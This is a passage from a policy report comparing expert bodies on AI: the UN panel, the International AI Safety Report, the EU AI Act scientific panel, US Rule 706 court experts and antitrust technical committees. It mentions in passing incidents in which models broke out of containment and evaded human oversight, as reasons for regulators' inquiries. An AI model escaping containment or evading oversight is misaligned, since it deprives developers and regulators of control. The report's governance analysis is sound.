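| Governments' role in the text | Comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line | None | Nominees comment on drafts |
| Final control of the text | Authors for the chapters; governments and authors together for the summary | The 40 members | The chair and writers |
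| Main funding | Voluntary contributions, mostly from governments | Three governments and a private fund | The British government |
| Industry's role | Companies do not finance the assessments | Four members work for big American technology companies | Developers comment on drafts |

The two AI bodies have gained speed by giving up most of the government commitment that makes an IPCC summary politically useful. The 117 countries that voted for the UN panel's members did not vote for its findings, so any of them can support the panel and still dismiss its report. Nominating an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report* does not commit a country to that report's findings either. The United States, which produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025 according to the UN panel's report, opposed the panel from the start.

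An approved summary would not have helped a government decide how to respond to the OpenAI incident that autumn, because the models would have been out of date by the time nearly 200 governments had agreed on the wording. Slower approval might make sense for parts of the subject that change little, such as how developers test models and what those tests cannot detect. A government that had accepted a paragraph on the limits of testing would find it harder to treat a developer's own results as proof of safety.

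Industry still has influence under the slower process, but exerts it in a different place. Oil-exporting states can argue over an IPCC summary at the approval session, where everyone knows whom they represent. A company employee on an expert panel speaks in a personal capacity, and readers don't see what the employee argued or how the argument was settled.

### When the same people lead several panels

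Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. The 2025 edition of the safety report lists four other contributors who now sit on the UN panel: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. It also lists Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat.

This probably helps to explain how the UN panel wrote its report in four months. Several of its members had already worked on one large review of the evidence and had its conclusions at hand. But readers may mistake agreement between the two reports for independent confirmation. The UN panel cites the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* for its claim that assurance of safety depends on developers' goodwill, and also for the progress of AI capabilities. Both claims may well be right, but a congressional aide who finds them in both reports is reading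 one assessment and a citation of it. A mistake in the first report could pass into the second without anyone checking the original studies.

Shared leadership also makes both bodies vulnerable to an attack on one person. Bengio's frequent public warnings about losing control of AI are only opinions, but he also has a professional stake. He is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he set up to develop safer AI, which could attract more money if governments took such warnings seriously. This stake is smaller and more remote than a salary from a developer, and his biography on the UN panel's website discloses the post. Someone who distrusts his views on catastrophic risk has a reason to discount both reports, though dozens of people with other views helped to write them.

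The UN could limit the damage without losing Bengio's knowledge. Experts who worked on neither report could review the panel's drafts, and the panel could cite the original studies wherever it now cites the *International AI Safety Report*. It could also rotate its co-chairs, since the resolution doesn't fix how long they serve. More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places, so the UN had other candidates.

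## What does the EU's AI panel gain from having its independence written into law?

The members of the UN panel have promised to be independent, but outsiders cannot read their declarations of interest. Members of the European Union's scientific panel on AI must by law be independent of industry. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act requires that the panel exist, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works.

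Because the rules are law, outsiders can check members against a written standard, and the panel, unlike the UN's, has a route to developers' internal documents. The law does less to protect the panel from the Commission, which chooses the members, provides the staff and can turn down the panel's requests.

### Choosing, paying and dismissing members

The European Commission invited applications for the panel in June 2025 and closed the call three months later. In its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), it asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as testing models, cyberattacks or measuring the computing power used in training.

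The regulation limits the panel to 60 people. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have one to three members, if suitable people apply and the panel still covers the subjects it needs. Nationals of these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. Member states, which had to approve the regulation, pressed for the quotas, according to *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Kai Zenner, who advises a centre-right member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the newest models. He wanted the Commission to ignore the quotas where they got in the way of expertise.

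The Commission nevertheless found someone from all 27 EU countries. By nationality, 49 of the 60 members count towards the four-fifths quota, one more than the minimum, and Belgium has as many members as Germany. The quotas probably make the panel more legitimate to national governments, whose authorities can also ask it for help, but they left the Commission less free to choose the strongest candidates.

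Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. They recommend a chair and vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints both. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested and that the Commission has appointed them to carry out, as rapporteur (the member who leads the work) or contributor. Members can also start work on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no pay for that.

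Under the regulation, the Commission can dismiss members who no longer meet the rules on independence or confidentiality, but not for disagreeing with it. The call for applicants was looser, and also allowed for dismissing members who can no longer contribute "effectively" to discussions. The Commission could still get rid of a troublesome member by declining to renew the appointment after two years.

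The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre run the panel's secretariat, which identifies and manages members' conflicts of interest. The panel adopts its own rules of procedure, but the secretariat must propose them and agree to them.

### The panel's two powers

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or when it believes that a model meets the AI Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for the developer. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents or information from a "provider", the Act's term for a developer that puts an AI model or system on the market.

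| | Qualified alert | Information request |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed | A simple majority of members (31 of 60) | A rapporteur, authorised by at least a third of members (20 of 60) |
| What the panel must show | Facts and reasons for suspecting the risk | That the task is impossible without the information, and that the request is no wider than necessary |
| Who can refuse | The AI Office, by closing the alert | The AI Office |
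| Must it give the panel reasons? | The regulation does not require it | Yes |
| Time limit for the AI Office | Two weeks from a complete alert | Two weeks from a complete request |

In both cases, the AI Office can ask for more information, and the two weeks start only when that information arrives. If the AI Office acts on an alert, it can demand information, evaluate the model or request changes from the developer. It must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

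An information request has to come from a rapporteur, and the Commission's side appoints the rapporteurs, so 20 members worried about a model cannot make a request without one. If the developer hands over documents, only the rapporteur and contributors can see them, for a limited time, and the AI Office can withhold them if it foresees a security risk. These limits protect trade secrets, but they mean that most of the panel must rely on what a few colleagues have read.

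An alert is the panel's strongest means of acting against the Commission's wishes, because any member can start drafting one at any time, but it is also the work most likely to go unpaid. The AI Office can close an alert without explaining why, and the regulation does not list alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish, so the public might never learn that 31 experts had warned about a model. An alert still puts the AI Office in a more awkward position than private advice would, because the office has to make a decision and would have a record of the warning if the model later caused harm.

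### The members appointed in June 2026

The European Commission appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026. It says most work in universities and the rest in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is one of three members from the same research centre at the University of Cambridge, and two others used to work there. The vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. Yoshua Bengio, who leads or helps to lead two other bodies, is an ordinary member.

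The regulation bars ties to AI providers but not to campaign groups. Mantas Mazeika, who was appointed to the panel (CAIS, 2026), works at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit known for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some panel members do not share its view, but a developer accused by the panel could well bring up his employer's position.

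### Do the rules exclude people who work for evaluators?

Some members come from organisations that evaluate AI models. Charlotte Stix was at Apollo Research when *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposed ways for governments to prepare for AI that escapes human control. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, whose measurements the UN panel cited. Evaluators need developers' permission to test unreleased models, and some charge developers for the work. A developer that disliked a member's vote could stop cooperating with that member's employer.

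Article 10 of the regulation bars members from being employed by a provider or having a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The rule applies to the individual, but an evaluator's employee has a contract with the evaluator, and a developer that pays for testing also contracts with the evaluator. Read literally, the rule does not cover evaluators' staff, whatever the quoted phrase means.

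Those closing words matter more for a member who has a personal contract with a developer, for example as a consultant, because they let the Commission decide that a particular contract is harmless. Some such exception is necessary, since anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a provider. But the Commission could also use the same words to allow a modest consulting fee. The call for applicants left them out and barred every contractual relationship, so the Commission's two texts set different standards.

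The AI Act's requirement of "independence from any provider" could be read more strictly, since an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to show that independence. The Commission appointed evaluators' staff anyway, so it evidently did not think working for an evaluator was disqualifying in itself. It could still have attached conditions, because the call allowed it to appoint people with a conflict of interest and exclude them from particular meetings, drafts or votes.

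The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest with their biographies, although the call promised measures to keep the forms out of search results. Applicants had to list their jobs, consultancies and advisory roles over the previous five years, and any opinions they had defended as a representative of some interest. They also had to list any support their research organisation had received from bodies with an interest in AI, including non-monetary support, which should cover free access to models. They had to declare shares only if they were worth more than €10,000 in one company or carried at least 5% of the votes.

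The form does not require amounts for research support, so a reader can learn that a developer supported an evaluator but not whether that support made up 2% or 60% of the evaluator's income. The AI Office is already working on a similar problem with the outside evaluators that test models under the AI Act. In October 2026 it published a report on the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It wants these evaluators to be free from developers' managerial, financial or operational influence, and has proposed scoring their independence. Applying the same financial score to panel members' employers would show how much those employers depend on developers.

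Evaluators have an opposing stake, because the panel advises on how to evaluate models and stricter demands for outside testing would bring them more work. Some also work for the Commission. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had quietly hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. The simplest remedy is for members who work for evaluators to step aside when the panel discusses their employer, its clients or rules that would directly affect its income, while still contributing to other work.

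The ban on working for developers also applies only during a member's term. Former employees, such as Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, are eligible as soon as they leave, and the regulation does not stop members from joining a developer the day after their term ends.

### Exclude conflicts or manage them?

*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, urged the Commission to keep anyone with a conflict of interest off the panel. It argued that AI companies had spent so much on universities and think tanks that the Commission could not manage such conflicts and had to eliminate them. It also warned that developers could get decisions overturned in court if the panel was not impartial, citing a successful challenge in a pharmaceuticals case earlier that year.

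The legal argument is ICCL's strongest. Once independence is a legal requirement, a developer can try to use a breach of it against the regulator, and any panel member's conflict of interest gives the developer's lawyers a possible argument. That includes a tie to a rival company, even if the member does not favour industry. A panel with looser rules would avoid this risk, but its advice would carry less weight in enforcement.

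Zenner took the opposite view of industry ties, writing that the best people often have research grants, testing contracts or policy work connected with companies. He thought this need not be a problem if enough other members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. He particularly wanted independent evaluators on the panel. But balance across the group does little about a rapporteur's financial stake when that rapporteur may be one of only three people who see a developer's documents.

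### Why industry sits on a separate body

ICCL suggested that if the Commission could not find enough experts without conflicts of interest, it should consider those with conflicts for the Advisory Forum, the AI Act's body for interested parties. The Commission says it chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, universities and civil society. Two EU agencies, for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and three standards organisations have permanent seats on the forum.

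The Act requires the forum to balance commercial interests against non-commercial ones, and small companies against larger ones. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that in November 2026 members elected one co-chair from the commercial side and one from the non-commercial side. The first is from Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, and the second is from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group. The forum gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board requests them, and cannot issue alerts.

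Because the two bodies are separate, a company's representative can argue openly for the company, and readers can discount the argument accordingly. The company employees on the UN panel, by contrast, serve as individuals. Experts on the EU panel can still learn from companies by holding hearings with interested parties, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the hearings concluded.

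Separation does not ensure that the forum is balanced. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL, a group that works on civil society law and has a staff member on the forum, counted only 36 registered non-profits among the 174 members. It worried that the forum could become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses". The count probably understates non-commercial membership, since it may leave out academics. ECNL's complaint about timing is stronger. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members, so the forum missed consultations on the Act's guidelines and on the amendments that legislators made in 2026.

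### The panel's work so far

The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring newer models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Commission's response to the incidents. Panel members then contributed questions to the information requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

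Unlike the UN panel, the EU panel published no assessment of the incidents, but a regulator put the EU panel's questions to the companies in a formal request. The answers may be more informative than the companies' public disclosures, though the public may see little of them.

At its first in-person meeting, on 23 November, the panel discussed how to begin work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's accounts of the meetings do not mention any qualified alert, and the AI Office itself made the information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel has influenced enforcement by cooperating with the AI Office, and the two have not yet disagreed publicly.

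Developers have therefore had little to object to, and the published criticism has been about the panel's membership and the strength of enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including developers' test results and how much computing power they used. The panel could advise on how to do this, but it has no laboratory of its own, and its members have other jobs.

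## What happens when a judge appoints an expert?

The EU's panel advises a regulator that has its own technical staff, but a US trial judge can usually ask only the experts hired by the two sides, and each side hires people who will help it win. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the judge appoint another expert, who works for neither side. Federal judges have had this power since 1975 but seldom use it.

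### Does the paying side change an expert's opinion?

Lawyers can get favourable testimony by choosing an expert who already agrees with them, or because an expert drifts towards their side after taking the job. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested for this drift separately from the effect of lawyers' choices.

Researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same four sex offenders from their files. The experts thought this was real consulting work. The researchers told some of them, chosen at random, that the prosecution had hired them, and told the rest that the defence had. Each expert met briefly with a lawyer from the supposed client, then scored the offenders on two standard scales. The Psychopathy Checklist requires judgements about traits such as remorse, while the Static-99R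 mostly counts facts such as age and past convictions.

Experts who believed they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they worked for the defence. On the Psychopathy Checklist the gap reached 0.85 standard deviations, so the average prosecution expert scored an offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. The gaps on the Static-99R were smaller, presumably because scoring it takes less judgement.

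Because the experts were randomly assigned to sides, their earlier opinions cannot explain the gap. But the researchers compared the two groups only with each other, so the results do not show which side's experts moved further from the score a neutral expert would have given. The experiment also covered only one kind of assessment, and nobody cross-examined the experts. The effect might be larger in real cases, which involve months of contact and larger fees, or smaller if experts take more care when they expect hostile questions.

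Nobody has run the same experiment on computer scientists. If the effect carries over, it should be strongest where they have to use judgement, such as deciding whether a chatbot's reply was harmful, and weaker where they count something, such as how often the chatbot gave out a phone number.

### What Rule 706 allows

Either a party or the judge can propose appointing an expert. The judge may order both sides to explain why the court should not appoint one, and may ask them to suggest candidates. The judge can then choose someone both sides accept or someone neither suggested, as long as the person agrees to serve.

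The judge must tell the expert what the job is, in writing or at a conference the parties can attend. The expert must report any findings to the parties. Either side may question the expert under oath before the trial (a deposition), call the expert to testify, and cross-examine the expert. Both sides may still call their own experts. The judge decides whether the jury learns that the court appointed this one.

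In most civil cases the parties pay the expert. The judge sets the fee, divides it between them, and can later charge it to the losing side like other court costs. The fee comes from public money in criminal cases and in disputes over compensation for property the government has taken.

Rule 706 leaves two gaps that matter for independence. It does not say whether the judge and the expert may talk privately after the first instructions, and it has no test for conflicts of interest. If a party appeals, the higher court can consider whether the expert was biased, but by then the trial is over.

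### Why judges seldom use it

In *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), Cecil and Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and training agency, tried to find out why judges so rarely appointed experts. They sent a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges. Of the 431 who answered, 86 had appointed an expert under Rule 706, and 45 of those had done so only once. One judge had appointed more than 20, as a routine step in asbestos cases where the medical experts contradicted each other. Cecil and Willging estimated the total at roughly 225 appointments.

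Of the judges who gave an opinion, 87% thought court-appointed experts could help in at least some cases. The researchers then interviewed judges by telephone, including some who had never appointed an expert, and asked 81 of them why judges so rarely used the power to appoint one. Judges could give more than one reason.

| Reason for not appointing an expert | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
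| Respect for the adversarial system, in which the parties present the evidence | 39 |
| Hard to find a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
| Hard to arrange payment | 14 |
| The need became clear too late | 13 |
| Judges know little about the procedure | 11 |

The questionnaire went out in 1988, five years before *Daubert* made judges gatekeepers for scientific testimony, so the share of judges who have used the rule may no longer be 20%. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court also reminded judges that they could appoint experts.

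Judges who had appointed experts reported little difficulty finding them, largely because they asked people they knew. That can work for a judge who wants a surgeon or an accountant. It would work less well in AI, where a judge may know nobody who has trained a large model, or only someone who did so at the company being sued.

Payment was a problem in the cases that most needed a neutral expert. Of the 45 judges who had appointed an expert once, 13 did so because at least one side offered no expert, usually for lack of money. In one case about contaminated water, the family's lawyer had not hired anyone to show that the children were injured. The judge could have ruled for the defendant but appointed an expert because children were involved. When one side is poor, the judge has to ask the other side to pay for evidence that may damage its own case, or find an expert who will work for little.

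Timing the appointment is harder in jury trials. Judges sitting alone sometimes appointed an expert on the eve of trial or later, since they could pause the case. Only one of the judges interviewed had appointed an expert that late in a jury trial, to have a handwriting expert check signatures. A case that depends on how someone tested an AI model would need much more preparation, so the judge would have to recognize the need for an expert months before the trial.

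Lawyers are unlikely to suggest that a judge appoint an expert. The judge first raised the idea in 54 of 61 cases. The parties formally opposed the appointment in only 16 of 68 cases, but that count probably understates their resistance because it leaves out judges who dropped the idea when the lawyers objected.

When judges did appoint an expert, the expert's view strongly influenced the result. Sometimes the expert's main contribution was to suggest how to resolve a factual dispute. One case concerned a school for children with disabilities whose site might have been on an earthquake fault. Distinguished geologists on both sides "had become advocates", and the defendants had refused to allow the tests that might have settled the matter. After the trial, the judge reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger,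 and the judge allowed construction to go ahead.

### The breast implant panel

The most ambitious use of Rule 706 concerned silicone breast implants. Thousands of women had sued the manufacturers, claiming that silicone had given them lupus, rheumatoid arthritis and other diseases of the connective tissue and immune system. Sam Pointer, a federal judge in Alabama, handled the early stages of the federal cases together. In 1996 he decided to appoint a single panel of scientists whose evidence judges across the country could use.

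Pointer had a separate group look for qualified, neutral candidates, and the lawyers could comment on them. He appointed four: Barbara Hulka, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina; Betty Diamond, an immunologist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York; Nancy Kerkvliet, a toxicologist at Oregon State University; and Peter Tugwell, a rheumatologist at the University of Ottawa. They read the published research, heard from the parties' experts and each wrote a chapter on their own field.

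The panel reported at the end of November 1998, about two years after it started. It cost close to $1 million, far more than any one woman's lawsuit could have covered. It found no good evidence that implants caused connective tissue disease or disturbed the immune system in a way that would cause it. Hulka and two colleagues had pooled earlier studies and found no increased risk among women with implants. They published that analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2000, so other epidemiologists could check it.

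Pointer had the panel members testify on videotape, which spared them from appearing at one trial after another. Most manufacturers had already agreed to large settlements with many of the women before the report came out, and Dow Corning, the best-known manufacturer, had been in bankruptcy since 1995. The report therefore mainly affected women who had not settled. Judges cited it when they excluded experts who blamed implants for these diseases, and few such claims got much further.

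In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, reviewed the research separately and reached the same conclusion as Pointer's panel. Scientists have since linked some textured implants to a rare lymphoma, but Pointer had asked the panel about connective tissue and immune disease, not cancer.

The panel's independence was easier to attack than its science. In 1999 the women's lawyers learned that Tugwell, while on the panel, had taken money from Bristol-Myers Squibb, whose subsidiary had made implants. The payments were not for work on implants. The lawyers asked Pointer to throw out the panel's report, but he refused, finding no sign that the money had influenced it.

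Tugwell was probably right that the payments had not influenced the report, because three other scientists had worked on it, the Institute of Medicine agreed with it, and anyone could check the published analysis. But many of the women already suspected the manufacturers of buying science, and the payments gave them a concrete reason to doubt the panel. Checks at the start could not have caught a payment that came later, but a duty to report new interests as they arose would have revealed it in time for the parties to object or for Tugwell to decline the money.

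### Other ways to get help

Rule 706 concerns experts who give evidence. Judges can also appoint a *technical adviser*, who advises the judge in private, does not testify and is usually not cross-examined. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), an appeals court upheld the use of an economist to help a judge calculate an injured baby's damages, but expected such appointments to be "hen's teeth rare".

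Robert Jones, a federal judge in Oregon, appointed four technical advisers in 1996 to help him judge whether the women's expert evidence in the implant cases before him was reliable enough for a jury. He excluded much of it that December, nearly two years before the national panel reported, but postponed the effect of his decision until he could see the panel's findings. Advisers are faster because the lawyers cannot question them at length, but this also gives the lawyers less chance to catch an adviser's mistake.

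A *special master* has more power than an appointed expert. Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can ask a master to supervise the exchange of evidence or, in some non-jury cases, to recommend findings of fact. The parties can object, and the judge then decides the disputed facts afresh. A master must also meet the same standard on conflicts of interest as a judge unless the parties agree otherwise, a requirement that Rule 706 does not set for appointed experts.

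Since 1999, courts in England have been able to order the parties in a civil case to share one expert on an issue, known as a *single joint expert*. Both sides instruct the expert and share liability for the fee, and the court can choose the expert if they cannot agree. As with every expert under English rules, the joint expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to whoever is paying. A party that is unhappy with the report can put written questions to the expert, and *Daniels v Walker* (2000) held that such a party may sometimes bring in its own expert. Sharing works best where the sum at stake is modest and the question is routine, such as the cost of a repair. If experts in the field are split, the choice of a joint expert may decide the issue.

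Australian courts often keep each side's experts but have them testify together. Under *concurrent evidence*, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing", the experts first meet without the lawyers and write down where they agree and why they differ. They then take the oath together, and the judge leads a discussion in which the experts can question each other and the lawyers can question them. A machine learning researcher is likely to notice a weak test much sooner than a lawyer. But each side still chooses and pays its own expert, so the method exposes the experts' allegiance to their side but does not remove it, and a confident speaker may do better than a careful one. Judges who have used the method generally like it, but that does not show that they reached better decisions.

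In *Blind Expertise* (2010), the American law professor Christopher Robertson proposed that an intermediary find a qualified expert for a party and pass on the case file and the fee without revealing which side asked. The party could then use the opinion or leave it out. A party might keep buying opinions until it got one it liked, so the other side would need to know how many it had bought.

| Method | Who chooses the expert | Who pays | Can the parties question the expert? |
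|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed expert | The judge | Usually both parties | Yes, before and during trial |
| Technical adviser | The judge | Varies | Usually not |
| Special master | The judge | The parties, or a fund in dispute | They can object to findings |
| Single joint expert | The parties, or the court if they disagree | Both parties | Mostly in writing |
| Concurrent evidence | Each party | Each party | Yes, and so can the other experts |
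| Blinded expert | An intermediary | The party that asked | Yes |

Blinding most directly addresses the bias that Murrie and colleagues measured, and it leaves the parties in charge of their own cases. It would be hard to arrange when an expert needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, because the expert would soon guess who was asking. It would be easier if the expert only had to grade a fixed set of chatbot conversations.

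### Does a neutral label mislead?

Some judges in the 1993 study doubted that neutral experts existed. "To appoint an expert is to decide the case," one of them said, adding that the expert would do so "according to personal values". Another thought judges were no better than the parties at telling whether an expert was neutral. On this view, a court appointment officially endorses one side of a scientific dispute. Lawyers and jurors know to discount an expert paid by one side, but they may not discount the court's expert, whose views can be just as strong.

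Experiments support part of this objection. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial with an expert on each side. Some jurors saw a version in which one expert had given an opinion without knowing which side had asked for it. Jurors found the blinded expert more credible, whichever side the expert supported. Blinding an expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for that expert's side and changed average damages by more than $100,000.

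The jurors had reason to give a blinded expert more weight, because blinding had removed one source of bias. But a blinded expert can still be wrong, or belong to one school in a divided field, and the experiment did not test whether jurors could tell a sound blinded opinion from a poor one. Court appointment offers less protection than blinding, since it ensures only that neither side picked the expert, yet it may impress jurors at least as much.

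Rule 706 addresses some of these problems. The judge can decide not to tell the jury that the court appointed the expert, and both sides can cross-examine the expert and call their own. How much cross-examination helps depends on whether the lawyers have an expert who can tell them what to ask, so a party that cannot afford one is still at a disadvantage.

Narrowing the question helps more. A chapter by Cecil and Willging, based on the same survey and also called *Court-Appointed Experts*, describes a lawsuit by residents who said a nearby factory had polluted their drinking water. The residents' expert had estimated eleven years of exposure from a single measurement, taken two years after the exposure ended. The judge asked the court's expert only whether scientists would accept an estimate made that way, not whether the pollution had made anyone ill. She said they would not, and without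 the estimate the residents lost. An expert's general opinions have much less influence on the answer to a question like that, and other scientists can check the answer.

The judge in the chatbot lawsuit could reasonably ask the expert whether several thousand scripted conversations are a fair sample of how people use the product. Whether the chatbot is "safe" would be a poor question, because the answer depends on how much risk is acceptable, which is for the jury to decide.

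Appointing several experts, as with the implant panel, also reduces the influence of any one person's views, but it is too expensive for most lawsuits. A cheaper remedy is to require every expert to disclose past work, funding and published positions to the parties before being appointed. The parties could then challenge an expert who has a conflict of interest, and use the expert's published opinions in cross-examination.

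### AI evidence in court so far

The closest precedent for a court-appointed expert on AI is an early software copyright case, *Computer Associates v. Altai*. The parties agreed that the judge should appoint a computer science professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He explained the programs, criticised the existing legal test and suggested one that fitted computer science better, which the trial judge adopted. The losing side argued on appeal that the judge had relied on him too heavily, but in 1992 the appeals court approved the judge's use of the expert because the judge had made the final decision. Judges in disputes over AI training data face a similar difficulty, since the legal question depends on what a model keeps from the works it was trained on.

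In the best-known rulings on AI evidence so far, judges have relied on the parties' experts or used none, instead of appointing their own. In a Washington state murder trial in 2024, the defence offered a phone video that an expert had sharpened with AI software. The prosecution's video analyst objected that the software had added detail the camera never recorded, and the judge excluded the sharpened video.

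That October a judge in New York, in *Matter of Weber*, considered a damages estimate that an expert had checked with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. The judge typed a similar question into Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. He ruled that a court must hold a hearing on the reliability of AI-generated evidence before admitting it. His experiment was sensible and quick, but neither side could cross-examine him about it. Three slightly different answers to one investment calculation are also little evidence of how often the chatbot is badly wrong.

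In January 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota excluded an expert's written testimony because it cited articles that did not exist. The state had hired the expert, a Stanford professor who studies AI and misinformation, to help defend a law against election deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI). Opposing lawyers noticed the false citations, which he said GPT-4o had introduced while he was drafting.

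Federal judges have seen few disputes over deepfakes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a January 2026 Federal Judicial Center survey, 15 of the 931 judges who responded said a litigant had challenged a photo, video or recording as a deepfake. The survey misses fakes that nobody questioned. One judge mentioned a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to an indictment. The government later dropped the case, though nobody has established that AI made the recordings.

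### Where Rule 707 stands

Draft Rule 707 would hold AI output that a party offers without an expert to the standards for expert testimony. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives a newer example than facial recognition in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He says no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He would address this with the hearsay rules, which restrict second-hand statements.

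In 2025 the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules voted eight to one to publish the first version of proposed Rule 707 for comment, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that the term "machine-generated" could cover location data and surveillance footage, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the problem the rule addresses already existed, especially in criminal cases.

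The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. The new version covers only "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. Furman reports that it would also ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can describe the system's training and use such tests to show that it is seldom wrong.

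Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches a particular answer, so for modern AI this exception might become the normal route. Much would then depend on the tests, and the developer has often run them or controlled access to the model. The revised draft would bring more experts into court, but the parties would still choose them. A judge who could not tell whether a developer's tests were sound could appoint an expert under Rule 706 to answer only that question.

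The new version must go out for public comment again before it can become a rule, and the committee wanted to hear from technology experts first. One witness had said in January at the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) that the extra time to get the rule right was "well worth it".

The committee's own use of experts again raised the question of what stake they had in the issue. Its meeting in Boston on 15 October opened with a panel on deepfakes, which a separate draft, Rule 901(c), addresses. Under that draft, a party that produced real evidence of an AI fabrication could make the other side prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Devin Norder of Meta said people could not tell the newest fakes from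 genuine media. Both have worked on labels and watermarks, which their companies promote as another way to establish where an image came from.

The panel also included a government scientist, a specialist from the federal defenders, a forensic witness and academics such as Hany Farid of Dartmouth. Farid co-founded a company that sells deepfake detection, so he has the opposite interest. The committee published the panellists' biographies in its agenda papers, so anyone could look up these ties. Headlines such as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported only the developer's view.

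## How do technical committees help courts supervise technology companies?

A court-appointed expert's job usually ends with the trial. If the judge in the chatbot lawsuit only awards damages, nobody has to watch the developer afterwards. But if the judge also orders the developer to repair its safety filter and keep it working, somebody has to check that it does, perhaps for years, inside systems the developer controls. US courts have given this work to technical committees. The best-known examples come from antitrust cases against Microsoft and Google, and both companies had to pay for the committee that watched them.

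### The Microsoft committee

In 2001 an appeals court upheld a ruling that Microsoft had illegally protected the monopoly of its Windows operating system. The company settled with the Justice Department, and in November 2002 a federal judge approved the settlement as a court order, called a decree. The decree restricted how Microsoft could treat computer makers and rival software firms, but did not break up the company. It also created a technical committee of three experts in software design and programming.

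The government plaintiffs picked one member of the Microsoft committee, Microsoft picked another, and those two picked the third. Nobody could join who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the past year, and members could not work for any of these companies until two years after they left the committee. Microsoft paid the members and their staff, gave them offices on its campus in Redmond, Washington, and let them interview employees and read its source code, the human-readable text of its programs. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for the Google committee from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, credits much of the Microsoft committee's success to this access.

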